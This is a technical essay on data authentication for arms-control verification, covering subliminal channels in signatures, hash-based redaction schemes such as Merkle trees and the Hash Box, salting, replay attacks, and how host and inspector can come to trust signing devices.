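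The signature (11, 1) is valid. An inspector that knows u will recover 9, the sum of the device's number and one that only the host and the device know. The inspector learns nothing from it, provided that the host chose at random. (With numbers this small, many sums share a factor with 22, and the two would have to draw again.)

The device can still halt before finishing a signature if the result does not contain the bits it is programmed to leak. If it restarts until ten chosen bits are correct, the host will see about a thousand halts. Desmedt counts a halt as one leaked bit, but does not call it subliminal, because the host can see it.

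The drawback is that the instrument and the host must exchange messages for every signature. A sealed instrument now needs an incoming line as well as an outgoing one, and the inspector may worry about what else the host could send through it. If the host's equipment fails, the instrument cannot sign. Hartl also describes a proposal by Bohli, Vasco and Steinwandt that avoids this exchange for a signature scheme called ECDSA by having the signer attach a proof that it made the signature properly.

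### Desmedt's active warden

Simmons published the problem in 1983 as a story about two prisoners who may exchange messages only if the warden can read them. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, call the story a ruse to interest academics in treaty verification, which was then classified. Simmons's warden mostly reads the messages. Desmedt proposed a warden who also changes them, and suggested that the host country could play this role in treaty verification.

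In his main protocol, the device answers random questions instead of signing. Its answers prove to the inspector that it knows a secret and that the message is its own. The host sits between them and disguises each answer while keeping it valid.

In a simplified example round with modulus 55, the device's secret is 12 and its public number is 34, the remainder when 12 squared is divided by 55.

1. The device picks 7 and sends its square, 49.
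2. The host picks 4, multiplies 49 by the square of 4, and passes on the remainder, 14.
3. The inspector tosses a coin and asks for a square root either of 14 or of 14 × 34. Suppose it asks for the second.
4. The device answers with 7 × 12, which leaves 29. The host checks that the square of 29 and 49 × 34 leave the same remainder, which is 16.
5. The host multiplies 29 by 4 and passes on the remainder, 6.
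6. The inspector checks that the square of 6 and 14 × 34 leave the same remainder, which is 36.

An impostor who does not know the secret can prepare for one of the questions but not both, so the chance of passing twenty rounds is about one in a million. The device might have chosen 7 as a hidden signal, but the inspector sees only 14 and 6, which depend on the host's random 4. Desmedt's full protocol also ties the answers to the particular message, so the host can disguise the proof but cannot use it to authenticate a different reading.

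The inspector's questions could also carry hidden messages, such as a command to the device. To prevent this, the host commits to random bits, uses them to flip some of the questions on their way to the device, and then shows the inspector which ones it flipped. The host has to commit first because it could otherwise choose the flips to its own advantage.

This protocol needs a live connection for every message. The proof convinces the inspector while it is taking place, but a transcript will not convince the United Nations a year later, so the protocol fails the requirement that a third party be able to settle disputes. Desmedt's signature version meets that requirement, but he concedes that it is less practical.

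Newer work has tried to get rid of the conversation. A *reverse firewall*, a term from 2015, sits outside a possibly corrupt device and cleans its output using only public information. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025), in announcing a secure messaging design, notes that the parties need to trust such a firewall no more than they trust the communication line. Ateniese and colleagues designed one for signatures that replaces each signature with a random valid one on the same message, so the inspector still gets a lasting record.

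Random replacement works only with signature schemes that let anyone replace one valid signature with another. In the squaring example, the host can turn 2 into 53 by subtracting it from 55, but it cannot get from 2 to 13 or 42 without knowing the factors of 55. A random swap would therefore erase only one of the two hidden bits.

Ateniese and colleagues also proved that the firewall has to shut down permanently when it receives an invalid signature. Otherwise, a device could leak its key bit by bit, producing a valid signature for each 1 and an invalid one for each 0. At a monitoring station, one electrical fault could therefore end the record until both sides agreed on a restart, and a host could cause such a fault on purpose. Where the parties can accept RSA, it is simpler to use a unique signature that the host verifies. Research on quantum-resistant methods is active, but much of it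 concerns other tasks. For example, *Subversion-resilient Key-exchange in the Post-quantum World* (Duverger, Fouque and colleagues, 2026) deals with agreeing on keys.

### Timing, modulation and the last digits

A perfect signature scheme prevents hidden messages only in the signature. The device can still hide them in the timing of the blocks it sends, the electrical form of the signal, or the measurements themselves.

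If a device is due to send a block every minute, it can pass on one bit each time by sending the block either on time or a hundredth of a second late. That adds up to 1,440 bits a day, enough to locate 144 silos. In *Timing Channels*, Van Vleck (1990) recalls telling a colleague around 1976 that such timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later, the colleague showed him two supposedly isolated programs on one computer. Text typed into one appeared in the other at teletype speed, because the second program was timing delays that the first one caused.

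The host can stop this by storing each block as it arrives and sending one block of fixed length every minute, in numerical order. The inspector gets its data slightly later and has to accept a constant stream instead of reports sent only when something happens, because the timing of such reports is itself a signal. The device can still signal by deliberately failing to produce a block, since the host cannot fill the gap with a valid one.

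The same buffer removes *analogue modulation*. A digital line carries ones and zeros as electrical pulses, and a device can send some pulses slightly stronger or earlier than normal. An ordinary receiver still reads the right digits, but a special one can measure the deviations. Desmedt acknowledges that his protocols do not address this and refers to an earlier solution by Simmons, in which the host intervenes in the signal. If the host reads the digits into memory and sends them again with its own transmitter and clock, the deviations disappear, and the signature remains valid because the digits have not changed.

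Messages hidden in the last digits of the readings are harder to block. A sensitive seismometer records small random movements of the ground and noise from its own electronics, so the final digits of each reading look random even when they contain no hidden message. A device can replace them with an encrypted message that looks equally random. Anderson and Petitcolas describe programs that hide data in pictures this way, by setting the lowest bit of each pixel.

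The readings can carry more hidden data than the signatures. A test-ban station produces about 10^8 bits a day, according to Anderson's chapter. If each reading takes 24 bits, that is about four million readings, and hiding one bit in each would carry about half a megabyte a day. Hiding a 252-bit message in one signature a minute would carry about 45 kilobytes a day.

Almost any filtering destroys data hidden in the last digits of a picture's pixel values, but a host cannot filter signed readings without invalidating the signature. Any rounding to remove hidden data therefore has to happen before the device signs the readings. The two sides could agree on a converter that produces no more digits than the treaty requires, and the host could inspect it separately from the signing unit. The inspector would want to be sure that the converter only rounds.

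Rounding the readings 4, 7, 31 and 9 to the nearest ten gives 0, 10, 30 and 10. The explosion is still obvious, but the inspector can no longer tell the 7 from the 9 and would miss a faint signal of 3 or 4. With binary readings, removing four bits makes the smallest recorded step sixteen times larger. Each unit of seismic magnitude represents a tenfold increase in amplitude, so the inspector loses about 1.2 units at the bottom of its range if those bits would have carried usable signal. It loses much less if they held mostly noise. Rounding increases the total noise by only about 4 percent when the rounding step is as large as the typical noise.

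Even after rounding, the last remaining digit is partly random, and the device can still hide data in it. When a reading falls near the boundary between two rounded values, the device can nudge it slightly to choose which value is reported. The host could compare the readings with those from its own seismometer nearby, but this can rule out hidden data only in digits that the host could have predicted. If the host could predict every digit, the inspector would learn nothing from the instrument beyond what the host's own records already contained. The two sides therefore have to agree on how many unpredictable bits a day the host will tolerate and how small an explosion the inspector needs to detect.

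## Host review, withholding and redaction of signed data

A host can read seismic data as they are sent, but some evidence takes longer to check. A photograph from a nuclear weapons plant may show both a seal and a secret component behind it, and security officers may want several days to go through a few hundred such pictures. If the host has the only copy during that time, the inspector has little reason to trust the pictures it later receives. *Host review*, a period in which the host holds and reads the data before the inspector receives them, therefore works only if something fixes the data's content before the review begins.

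### One print for each side

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. Its inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, let inspectors bring an instant camera and ask for a photograph. The host's escort took the picture, and each side received one of the camera's duplicate prints. Members of both teams also signed each measurement when they took it.

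According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment*, each team carried two Polaroid cameras and asked for a photograph when something at the site did not match the treaty documents and the escort could not explain it. The prints went into the inspection report. Officials in either capital could then take the question to a joint commission in Geneva.

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) also used instant prints to document unresolved questions. Its inspection protocol, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, gave the host one hour to comment on the inspectors' written report and countersign it, and each side kept a copy of the report.

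If either side altered its print, the other could reveal the change by producing its own. The host protected its secrets by controlling where the camera pointed, and it had no time to study the result alone. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which is not yet in force, would give the host much more control. It would let the host examine every photograph and measurement from an on-site inspection, and the host could keep photographs "or parts thereof" that show sensitive sites unrelated to the inspection. But if the host cuts out part of a photograph, the inspectors need a way to tell whether it has also changed the rest.

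### The Red Box

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, designed a device called the Red Box for monitoring warheads. As Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014), in *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data*, explain, it combines secret and public keys and sends the data to the host first:

1. Each sensor authenticates its readings to the box with a secret key that the two share.
2. The box checks that the readings came from a genuine sensor and signs them with its own private key.
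3. The host receives the signed data, reviews them and redacts them if necessary.
4. The host forwards the rest to the inspector, who checks the box's signature.

Shared keys suit small sensors because a message authentication code takes little computing power. Anyone who holds a shared key can forge readings, but this risk matters less when only the sensor and the box hold the key and the host needs only the box's public key. However, both sides depend heavily on the box, because anyone who extracts its private key can sign false readings for every sensor attached to it.

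Ordinary signatures make redaction awkward. If the box signs an hour of readings as one file, a host that deletes a single reading invalidates the signature on all of them. If the box signs each reading separately, the host can drop any reading and the signatures on the rest stay valid. But the inspector learns of the data only when the host forwards them, and so may not notice that a reading is missing. The inspector needs to know that the data exist before the host forwards them, and the host needs a way to remove a piece that leaves a visible gap.

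### A hash at the moment of capture

The early notice can be as short as 32 bytes. Hughes (2021), in *Review and Redaction-Tolerant Image Verification Using Cryptographic Methods*, proposed giving the inspector a hash of each photograph as soon as the camera has taken it. (Robert Hughes works at AWE, the British nuclear weapons establishment.)

His prototype connected a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, to a digital camera. The Raspberry Pi triggered the shutter, read each picture as soon as the camera had saved it, and computed its SHA-256 hash. The picture stayed on the camera's memory card, and the hash went onto a separate card. In an inspection, the host would take the camera and the inspector would take the card of hashes. When the host later releases a picture, the inspector hashes it again and compares the results. If the host has changed even one pixel, the hashes will differ.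 If the host withholds a picture, the inspector will have a hash with no matching picture and will know that one is missing.

The host would supply the camera and the blank card for the hashes, and the inspector would supply the computer, which the host keeps afterwards. Each side could pick some of the other's items at random and take them apart. Hughes also suggests limiting the inspector's card to about 256 kilobytes so that it cannot hold pictures. That limit is too high, because a small compressed photograph fits in 256 kilobytes, while 500 hashes stored as text need only 32 kilobytes. A better safeguard is for the host, which has the pictures, to compute every hash itself and confirm before the inspector leaves that the card contains only those hashes.

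### Removing one-eighth of a picture

Hughes illustrates redaction with a photograph from Letterpress, a 2017 exercise in which Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States rehearsed a warhead inspection. The photograph shows inspectors on their way to a weapon store. The last person in the group is carrying a sheet of paper, which Hughes treats as secret for the example.

If the whole picture had a single hash, blacking out the paper would change that hash, and the inspector could no longer verify any of the picture. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The software cuts the picture into eight equal pieces, a to h, and hashes each one. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes, and repeats this until one is left. This *root hash* commits to all eight pieces but is no longer than an ordinary hash. The inspector receives it when the camera takes the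 picture.

The sheet of paper is in the fifth piece, e. The host releases the other seven pieces together with the hash of the original e, which begins 55eac164. The inspector then does the following:

1. Hash the seven released pieces and put the host's hash for e in its place among them.
2. Join the eight hashes as ab, cd, ef and gh, and hash each pair.
3. Join the four results as abcd and efgh, and hash each pair.
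4. Join the last two and hash them to get the root.

The result begins 9a819007, the same as the root recorded during the inspection, so seven-eighths of the picture is genuine. If the inspector instead hashes the blacked-out version of e, the root begins 1da5a97e and the check fails.

The host cannot use the gap to hide a change elsewhere. If it altered piece f, it would need a false hash for e that still produced the original hash further up the tree, and finding one would amount to breaking SHA-256. However, the inspector has only the host's word for what piece e showed.

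Withholding an eighth of a picture to hide one sheet of paper is wasteful, and smaller pieces would reduce the loss. The tree also keeps the proofs short. Someone who has only piece b can verify it with three hashes, those for a, cd and efgh. With 1,024 pieces, verifying one piece takes ten hashes. A host that withholds all of e, f, g and h can supply one joint hash instead of four.

### The Hash Box

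*The Hash Box*, by Hughes, Boydston and colleagues, describes a device from 2023 that applies the idea to a whole memory card of files. It costs about $100, and its designers chose a slow processor with little memory because the two sides can examine a simple device more thoroughly. When someone inserts the card, the device hashes every file, sorts the hashes in numerical order, and hashes the sorted list. A small screen displays the result, called the root hash, four bytes at a time so that everyone can write it down.

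The sorted list replaces the Merkle tree. Its order depends only on the hashes, so the device does not have to store file names, and the files can be in any order on the card. The root therefore does not protect the file names, but it does protect a date or location recorded inside a picture file.

After review, the host copies the files it is willing to release onto a new card, along with a list of the names and hashes of the files it rejected. The inspector's software hashes the released files, adds the hashes of the rejected ones, sorts the list and computes the root.

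The team tested the prototype in three ways. First, the Hash Box and a PC each read an unaltered card and computed the same root. Second, the PC received all the files but one, plus the hash of the missing file, and confirmed that the rest were unaltered. Third, after the Hash Box had reported its root, somebody drew a red circle on a jacket lapel in one of the pictures, and the PC computed a different root.

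The toy hash used earlier for the seismometer readings, the remainder after dividing by 55, can reproduce all three results. Suppose three files have hashes 50, 12 and 37.

| Test | Sorted list of hashes | Calculation | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 12, 37, 50 | 12 + 74 + 150 = 236 | 16 |
| One file redacted, its hash (37) supplied | 12, 37, 50 | 12 + 74 + 150 = 236 | 16 |
| One file altered, so that its hash changes from 50 to 22 | 12, 22, 37 | 12 + 44 + 111 = 167 | 2 |

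These tests show that the method works when everybody follows the procedure, but the team did not try to defeat the device. One weak point is the time between taking the pictures and hashing them. Hughes's camera attachment hashes each picture immediately, but the Hash Box hashes the card later, so the inspector has to keep the card in sight until then unless the camera has already signed the files.

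The device's 32 kilobytes of data memory also limit it to a few hundred hashes. Cutting each of 300 photographs into eight pieces would produce 2,400 hashes, which need about 77 kilobytes. A Merkle tree would fit, because the device could build it while reading the data and keep at most one unfinished hash for each of about twelve levels. But the tree would need an agreed order for the files, which the sorted list makes unnecessary.

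### When a hash gives the data away

Although a hash function cannot be reversed, anyone can hash a guess and see whether the result matches, so a hash can reveal short or predictable data. Hughes's statement that nothing can be inferred about the original from its hash is wrong for such data. It is reasonable for a large piece of a photograph, because the camera's electronic noise makes the exact pixel values unpredictable.

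Suppose the host withholds a reading of how full a storage tank is, recorded as a whole percentage from 0 to 100, but the inspector has its hash. The inspector can compute the hashes of all 101 possible readings in well under a second and find the one that matches.

Longer records can be vulnerable too. The Hash Box's designers expect it to handle electronic access logs as well as photographs. If each line of a log had its own hash, the inspector might try every combination of 10,000 badge numbers, 50 doors and the 1,440 minutes of the day. Trying all 720 million combinations would take 72 seconds at ten million hashes a second. Cutting photographs into very small pieces creates the same risk, since every pixel in a small overexposed patch may have the maximum value.

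The remedy is a *salt*, a random number that the device adds to each item before hashing it. The host releases the salt with each reading it releases, so that the inspector can recompute the hash, and withholds the salt for any reading it withholds. With a 128-bit salt, the inspector would have to try 101 possible readings with each of 2^128 salts, or about 3 × 10^40 combinations. Every item needs its own salt, because if a whole record shared one, the host would reveal it with the first reading it released, and the inspector could then guess all the others.

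Neither Hughes's scheme nor the Hash Box adds salts, but newer designs in other fields protect against guessing. *Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange* (2025) covers lists of a program's components, which companies may want to publish only in part. Component names are easy to guess, so the paper's scheme builds its Merkle tree from commitments to the entries instead of bare hashes.

If the inspector's engineers built the device that chooses the salts, the salts could reveal withheld readings in two ways. The device could use a sequence that only looks random, which would let the inspector predict the salts and guess the withheld readings as before. Or it could hide messages in the salts of the readings that the host releases. At one released reading a minute, 128-bit salts could carry 23 kilobytes a day, including an encrypted copy of everything the host withheld.

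The host can prevent both by choosing the salts itself. This does not help it cheat, because it still cannot find two different readings with the same hash, as long as the salts have a fixed length and the hash function is sound. The host could load one long secret number, a *seed*, into the device at the start, and the device would compute each salt by hashing the seed together with the reading's sequence number. Because the host knows the seed and the readings, it can recompute every salt, every hash and the root before releasing anything. If the signature scheme also allows only one valid signature per message, the device cannot vary how it authenticates the data. The device must stay with the host afterwards, because its memory may contain the seed.

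### Redactable signatures and digital credentials

*Redactable signatures* remain valid after somebody removes parts of the message. Cryptographers have studied them since about 2002. In the simplest kind, the signer signs a root hash over salted items. Other kinds aim for properties that this construction lacks. For example, *Redactable Signature with Compactness from Set-Commitment* (2022) aims for a signature that stays small.

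*Modification tolerant signature schemes* (2022) describes a scheme that leaves no trace of the removed parts in the signature. For six readings, for example, the device could separately sign four overlapping groups, 1-2-3, 1-4-5, 2-4-6 and 3-5-6. To remove reading 1, the host deletes it and the signatures on the first two groups. The last two groups still cover readings 2 to 6. The inspector has no hash of reading 1 to test guesses against, so salts are unnecessary. But if the host removes a second reading, at least one of the others can no longer be verified, and removing both 1 and 6 means deleting all four signatures. The parties therefore have to decide in advance how many redactions the scheme should tolerate.

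This method does not combine well with Hughes's. It protects reading 1 only if the inspector never saw the deleted signatures, whereas Hughes's method gives the inspector a commitment to the complete data at the moment of capture. A host that withholds all the signatures from the inspector until it finishes its review gets better secrecy, but the inspector loses the early notice that the record exists.

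*A t-out-of-n Redactable Signature Scheme* (2022) divides the power to redact among several parties and requires a minimum number of them to cooperate on any redaction. A treaty could use this to stop the host from redacting alone. However, the scheme's definition of privacy does not protect the removed parts from the redactors, so an outside body that shared the power to redact might learn what the host wanted to hide.

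Digital identity documents already use salted hashes on a large scale. In SD-JWT, an internet standard for credentials, the issuer hashes each item with its own salt and signs the list of hashes. A person can then prove their age to a shop without revealing their address. The international standard for driving licences on mobile phones works similarly. The designers of these standards could assume that the authority issuing a licence has no reason to smuggle messages out through the salts, which a host cannot assume about an instrument that an adversary built.

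The inspector also needs redactions to be visible, but some of these systems are designed to hide them. Many redactable signature schemes are designed for *transparency*, which in this field means that a reader cannot tell whether anybody has removed anything. SD-JWT lets issuers add decoy hashes to hide how many items a credential contains. A treaty should rule out both features so that the inspector can count the redacted items.

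### Replay of prepared data

A hash proves that a picture has not changed since the device hashed it, but the picture may have been false from the start. Hughes considers a host that photographs intact seals before the inspection and hides the pictures in the camera. When the inspector asks for a photograph of a broken seal, the camera supplies an old picture of an intact one. The old picture's hash is correct, and the host later releases a picture that matches it.

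Hughes suggests two defences. The first is a *totem*, an object in the scene that only the inspector knows about beforehand. Inspectors can serve as a crude totem by standing in the picture and making a gesture. The second is to include the date and time in the data that the device hashes. The inspector chooses when each photograph is taken, notes the time to the second, and later checks it against the time in the file.

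The timestamp offers little protection if the host supplied the camera, because a rigged camera can write the current time into an old picture before the device hashes it. A totem is harder to fake, but Hughes accepts that a sophisticated host could insert the right totem into a prepared picture as the inspector takes the photograph. He expected the cost of doing this to deter hosts, which is less reassuring now that image-editing software has improved. He also suggests that the inspector could provide the camera and leave it behind, or both sides could agree on an ordinary commercial model.

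Unattended cameras need something that takes the inspector's place in the picture. The Office of Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation R&D's *Multi-Layered Video Authentication for Treaty Inspection Regimes* outlines a project to insert authentication data into the video from a remote camera in real time. For instruments that produce numbers, the inspector can send a fresh random number, which the instrument signs along with its reading. This shows that the signature is new, but it shows that the reading is new only if nobody could have fed an old one into the instrument.

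The planned successor to the Hash Box would also hash its own firmware so that the parties could check that nobody had changed it. Altered firmware could simply display the expected hash, so the user would first set a random number on 32 switches, and the device would hash this number together with the firmware. Altered firmware could not store the hashes for all four billion settings, because they would take up about 137 gigabytes and the device has only 128 kilobytes of program memory. However, the original firmware fills only a quarter of that memory, so altered firmware could keep a copy of the original and hash the copy. The designers therefore plan to look at filling the empty space with pseudorandom numbers.

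### Missing data

With Hughes's camera, the inspector is present and receives a hash of every photograph, so the host cannot remove one without the inspector noticing. An instrument that runs unattended for months has to provide this protection itself. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a family of Sandia sensors, including door switches, motion detectors and cameras, that sign all data at the source and number every message. *2022 Data Authentication Demonstration* (Brotz, Connolly and colleagues) reports that the four countries behind Letterpress tried one of these sensors in June 2022 at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant.

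The inspector can detect a gap in the running numbers only when a later message arrives. If a door switch reports only when somebody opens the door, the host can hold back message 58, and the inspector will notice nothing until message 59. If the host holds back everything from 58 on, the inspector cannot tell whether messages are missing or the door has stayed shut. A *heartbeat* solves this problem because the switch sends a signed message every hour, whether or not the door has moved, and the host has to explain any hour without one.

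A *hash chain* also lets the inspector check the content of missing messages if the host releases them later. Each message includes the hash of the one before it, so if the host withholds message 58 and later releases it, the content has to match the hash in message 59, which the inspector already has. Somebody who stole the signing key in the meantime could sign a new version of message 58, but it would not match that hash.

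These precautions matter more when the host's review is long. If the host may hold data for seven days, the inspector might learn of a gap a week late. To shorten this delay, the instrument can produce a signed root hash every hour. The host recomputes the hash and forwards it at once, then sends the readings after its review. The inspector then knows within the hour that a record exists and that its content is fixed.

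Some proposals for counting warheads go further and withhold almost everything by default. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) describes a system in which each warhead has a "passport", a string of data about its characteristics and movements. The two sides exchange hashes of the passports and update them periodically. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes chaining the commitments for each warhead over its life, so that the owner cannot rewrite the warhead's history, and letting the other side issue periodic challenges. The scheme combines American and Russian hash functions so that neither country has to rely entirely on the other's.

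If the inspector chooses at random which records the host must open, a small sample is quite effective at finding false ones. Suppose 5 percent of the records are false. The chance that a sample of 60 contains only genuine records is about 0.95^60, or 4.6 percent, so the inspector would find a false one about 95 percent of the time. The host might refuse to open a record that would expose it, so the inspector needs a way to interpret refusals.

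### How much the host may withhold

With all these methods, the inspector can see a gap but cannot tell whether the host was protecting a legitimate secret or concealing a violation, so the parties have to agree on how to treat gaps. The test-ban protocol describes what a host may withhold but not how much. The CFE Treaty said that the places a host closed to inspectors should be as few and as small as possible, which is also vague. More usefully, it required the host to declare whether a closed place contained any tanks or other equipment limited by the treaty and, if so, to satisfy the inspectors that there were no more than it had declared.

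A simple percentage would be a poor limit on withholding for many instruments. A host allowed to withhold 1 percent of a seismometer's data could remove more than 14 minutes a day, which is ample time to hide the signal of an explosion. Withholding 1 percent of a few hundred photographs would remove three or four, which might do no harm if the inspector could photograph the same seals again from another angle. The limit should depend on what could happen during a gap and on whether other evidence covers it.

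The timing of a gap also matters. Suppose an honest host withholds one record in fifty for legitimate reasons, while a host that had broken the agreement would certainly withhold the record that proved it. If the record for a suspicious hour is missing, the odds of a violation become fifty times higher. Odds of 1 to 1,000 become 1 to 20, which would justify further questions but hardly an accusation. If an honest host would withhold half its records, the same gap only doubles the odds. A host can therefore make its gaps less incriminating by routinely withholding many records, which is a reason to limit the total number withheld as well.

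An agreement could give the host a fixed number of days to review each record, require a reason for every redaction, and oblige it to offer other evidence when it exceeds its allowance. It could also borrow from the test-ban protocol the right to place photographs under joint seal on the host's territory. If the inspector has the hash, a third party trusted by both sides could later open the seal, confirm that the photograph is the original, and report whether it shows a violation without handing it over. The host would still have to let the third party in. If a government keeps the recordings, as Iran did from 2021 with data from IAEA cameras, the other side can respond only by political means.

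## Whether either side can trust the device that signs

Signatures and hashes protect data only from the moment the device computes them. A host that can change the readings before then, or change the device, can get valid signatures on false data. Baldwin (2014), in *Spent Fuel NDA Project*, considered what an inspector would need in order to trust an unattended instrument that measures used reactor fuel in a cooling pond. He concluded that cryptography may be necessary but is "by no means sufficient". The inspector also has to know, at the time of the measurement, which fuel assembly is in the instrument, where it sits relative to the detectors, whether anything nearby is adding or blocking radiation, and whether the detectors are running at the right voltage.

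### How a genuine signature ends up on false data

The host can distort what the device measures without tampering with the device itself, for example by packing a seismometer in foam or putting a more radioactive object beside a radiation detector. The inspector's main defence is to control the surroundings and look for inconsistencies. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes both for the test-ban network. The equipment stands in a locked vault or building with a switch that reports any intrusion, and analysts watch for sudden changes in the background and compare each station's signal with the rest of the network. Comparing stations works well for a large event that many of them record. It works much less well for a small explosion that only the nearest station can detect, and such explosions are the main reason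 for wanting a station nearby.

The host can also change the data between the sensor and the signer. In the fuel instruments that Baldwin (2016) considers in *Final Report for FY15 Spent Fuel Project Task 12*, the detectors are underwater and a cable connects them to electronics above. Somebody with access to the cable could add or remove pulses, and the electronics would sign the result. The best solution is to put the sensor and the signer in one tamper-indicating enclosure, but none of Baldwin's instruments fitted in one. If the two are separate, each sensor can authenticate its readings to the signing unit, as in the Red Box, but then each sensor needs its own key and protection. A false command sent to the detector could also change its settings, so Baldwin adds that instruments may need to authenticate their inputs. Baldwin also asks for a vulnerability assessment of the whole system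 before anyone deploys it.

Altered firmware can do the same damage inside the enclosure. The inspector can hash the program and compare the result with the agreed version, but this covers only the files that the inspector thinks to hash. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, point out that a hash of the analysis program will not reveal a changed setting that makes the program load a different library. Hashing the program also does not check the hardware.

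Finally, anyone who copies the private key can sign data without the device. Sandia's item monitor, an electronic seal for containers and doors, has two defences against this. Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2017), in *Non-RF Chain of Custody Item Monitor (CoCIM) Development Report*, explain that the unit creates its keys in its own hardware when first switched on, so no one has to load a key from outside, and that it destroys the private key if it detects tampering with its case. These defences do not address rigged key generators, or attacks that never open the case, such as measuring the chip's power consumption while it signs. One possible remedy is to divide the key between two devices from different suppliers, so that neither can sign alone.

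The host can also replace the whole unit with one that has a different key. The substitute's signatures will be valid under its own public key, so the inspector must know the original unit's public key to detect the swap. Brotz and colleagues call the public key the most security-critical piece of information and advise the inspector to read it immediately after the two sides initialise the unit.

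### Who has the device last

A host that allows a foreign device near a warhead wants to open and test the device first, and to keep it afterwards in case it recorded something. The inspector has to assume that the host could use this access to alter the device.

The equipment rules in New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, strongly favoured the host. As Vavrek and colleagues describe them, inspectors who brought their own radiation equipment had to send it to the host 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it with an inspector present, and kept it in the host's own facility between uses. The inspectors' own checks mostly confirmed that the count rose near a calibration source. This was tolerable because the equipment was a simple neutron counter, used mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. A future treaty that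 measured warheads directly would need more complex equipment and better checks.

Traditionally, whichever side builds the equipment also gets it last. For most IAEA inspections, the inspector designs and builds the instrument and then gives the host a chance to certify it. Some American systems for measuring warheads reversed the roles. MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that gives each side a private examination:

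1. The two sides design the system together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host certifies several copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home.
4. The inspector's laboratory examines the copy it took home, by any method it likes.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy on site and then use it.

The host is then the last to examine the working copy in private, while the inspector has unlimited time to examine the duplicate. On-site testing remains difficult because a realistic test of a system that measures warheads needs kilograms of plutonium or uranium, which the host would have to supply. It is also hard to see how the inspector could put a test object inside without the host knowing which one it was. An electronic pulse generator could imitate the signals but would not test the detectors.

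### What "no secret keys" can mean

MacArthur and colleagues found that the two sides want much the same things from a design. Both want it to be simple and modular, with places where each can examine it. Neither side may supply a "black box", meaning any part or procedure that the other does not fully understand. In their slides, they also list "No secret keys" under this heading, as a rule for both sides.

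The slides do not explain the rule, and a literal reading would ban every device that signs, because an instrument's private key must stay secret from the host, who could otherwise forge its data. The problem hardly arises in the system MacArthur and colleagues had in mind, because the inspectors are in the room and can read the result off a panel of red and green lights. An instrument that must run for months without inspectors present needs some other proof of where its data came from.

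A more useful reading is that neither side may put in a key that it knows and the other does not. An American seismometer with a key from an American laboratory would break this rule. A device that makes its own key after both sides have sealed it would comply, and the item monitor works roughly this way. But nobody can look inside to see whether the key is random, so the key generator is the kind of part the ban on black boxes was meant to exclude. Both sides would have to examine its design closely and test copies of it.

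Storing the key causes a smaller problem. MacArthur and colleagues also want the system to retain nothing sensitive when it is switched off. The key is not a host secret, but memory that keeps it through a power cut might also keep part of a measurement. The host could accept a separate memory just large enough for the key, or require the device to make a new key each time it starts. With a new key each time, the inspector would have to collect the new public key after every power cut and make sure that the host had not substituted its own device in the meantime.

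Where the inspector can be present, the designers can do without keys altogether, as they did in Hughes's camera attachment and the Hash Box.

### Picking units at random and taking them apart

Hughes's design uses many cheap parts, so the two sides can easily test some of them to destruction. The host picks one of the inspector's small computers for the inspection and another to take apart, and the inspector does the same with the host's memory cards. Hughes concludes that any attempt at subversion "runs a high risk of detection", but the risk depends on how many units the two sides test and how many the cheater has altered.

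Suppose one of n units is altered. If the examiner takes apart k units at random, the chance of finding the altered one is k/n. An examiner who takes apart one of ten units has a 10 percent chance of finding it. However, the altered unit also has only a 1 in 10 chance of being the one in use, so the cheat is as likely to be caught as to succeed.

A cheat can improve its chances by altering more units. The table shows the chances with ten units, assuming that an examiner who takes apart an altered unit always recognises it.

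| Altered units out of ten | Caught, one tested | In use and not caught, one tested | Caught, three tested | In use and not caught, three tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 53% | 13% |
| 5 | 50% | 28% | 92% | 6% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With one test, the cheat does best by altering half the units, which gives a 28 percent chance of success and a 50 percent chance of being caught. With three tests, the cheat's best chance of success is about 13 percent. More testing cannot reduce this below 10 percent, because a cheat who alters only one unit still has a 10 percent chance that it will be the one in use. Reducing the chance further requires more units to choose from, which is affordable for memory cards and small computers but much less so for large radiation detectors.

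The assumption about the examiner matters even more. If the cheat alters all ten units and the examiner has an even chance of noticing the change, the cheat succeeds half the time. Taking apart a second unit may not help, because an examiner who missed a change inside one chip will probably miss the same change in the next.

MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, warn against treating random selection as a cure-all. The inspector can examine one copy of the device in their own laboratory instead of the host's facility, with time to reverse-engineer all of it, but the result applies to the working copy only if nobody has changed either copy since the selection. The inspector therefore has to keep track of both the working copy in the host's country and the other copy on its way to the laboratory. The paper recommends building large detectors from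 modules, and shows a neutron detector made of six slabs, so that an inspector can take home a slab instead of the whole detector. Very small modules are cheaper to ship and test but easier to swap unnoticed.

Selection also has to come before key generation in a device that signs. If each copy already had its own key, the copies would not be identical, and examining one would not reveal whether somebody knew the other's key.

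### Examining the device afterwards

Hughes and colleagues chose a simpler arrangement for the Hash Box. After use, the side that supplied the box gives it to the other side, which can examine it in detail. The box is cheap enough for the supplier to give one away each time. A supplier who had altered the box would hand over the evidence with it, unless the altered program had already erased itself.

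If the inspector supplies the box, the host keeps it after use, which suits the host because the box has read its photographs. But the inspector then cannot examine the box again to find out whether the host interfered with it before use. If the host supplies the box, the inspector can examine it afterwards, but the host has to give away a device that has read every photograph before review. The firmware leaves 96 kilobytes of program memory empty, which is enough to hold a small photograph, so a cautious host would want to replace the memory chip or check its contents before handing the box over.

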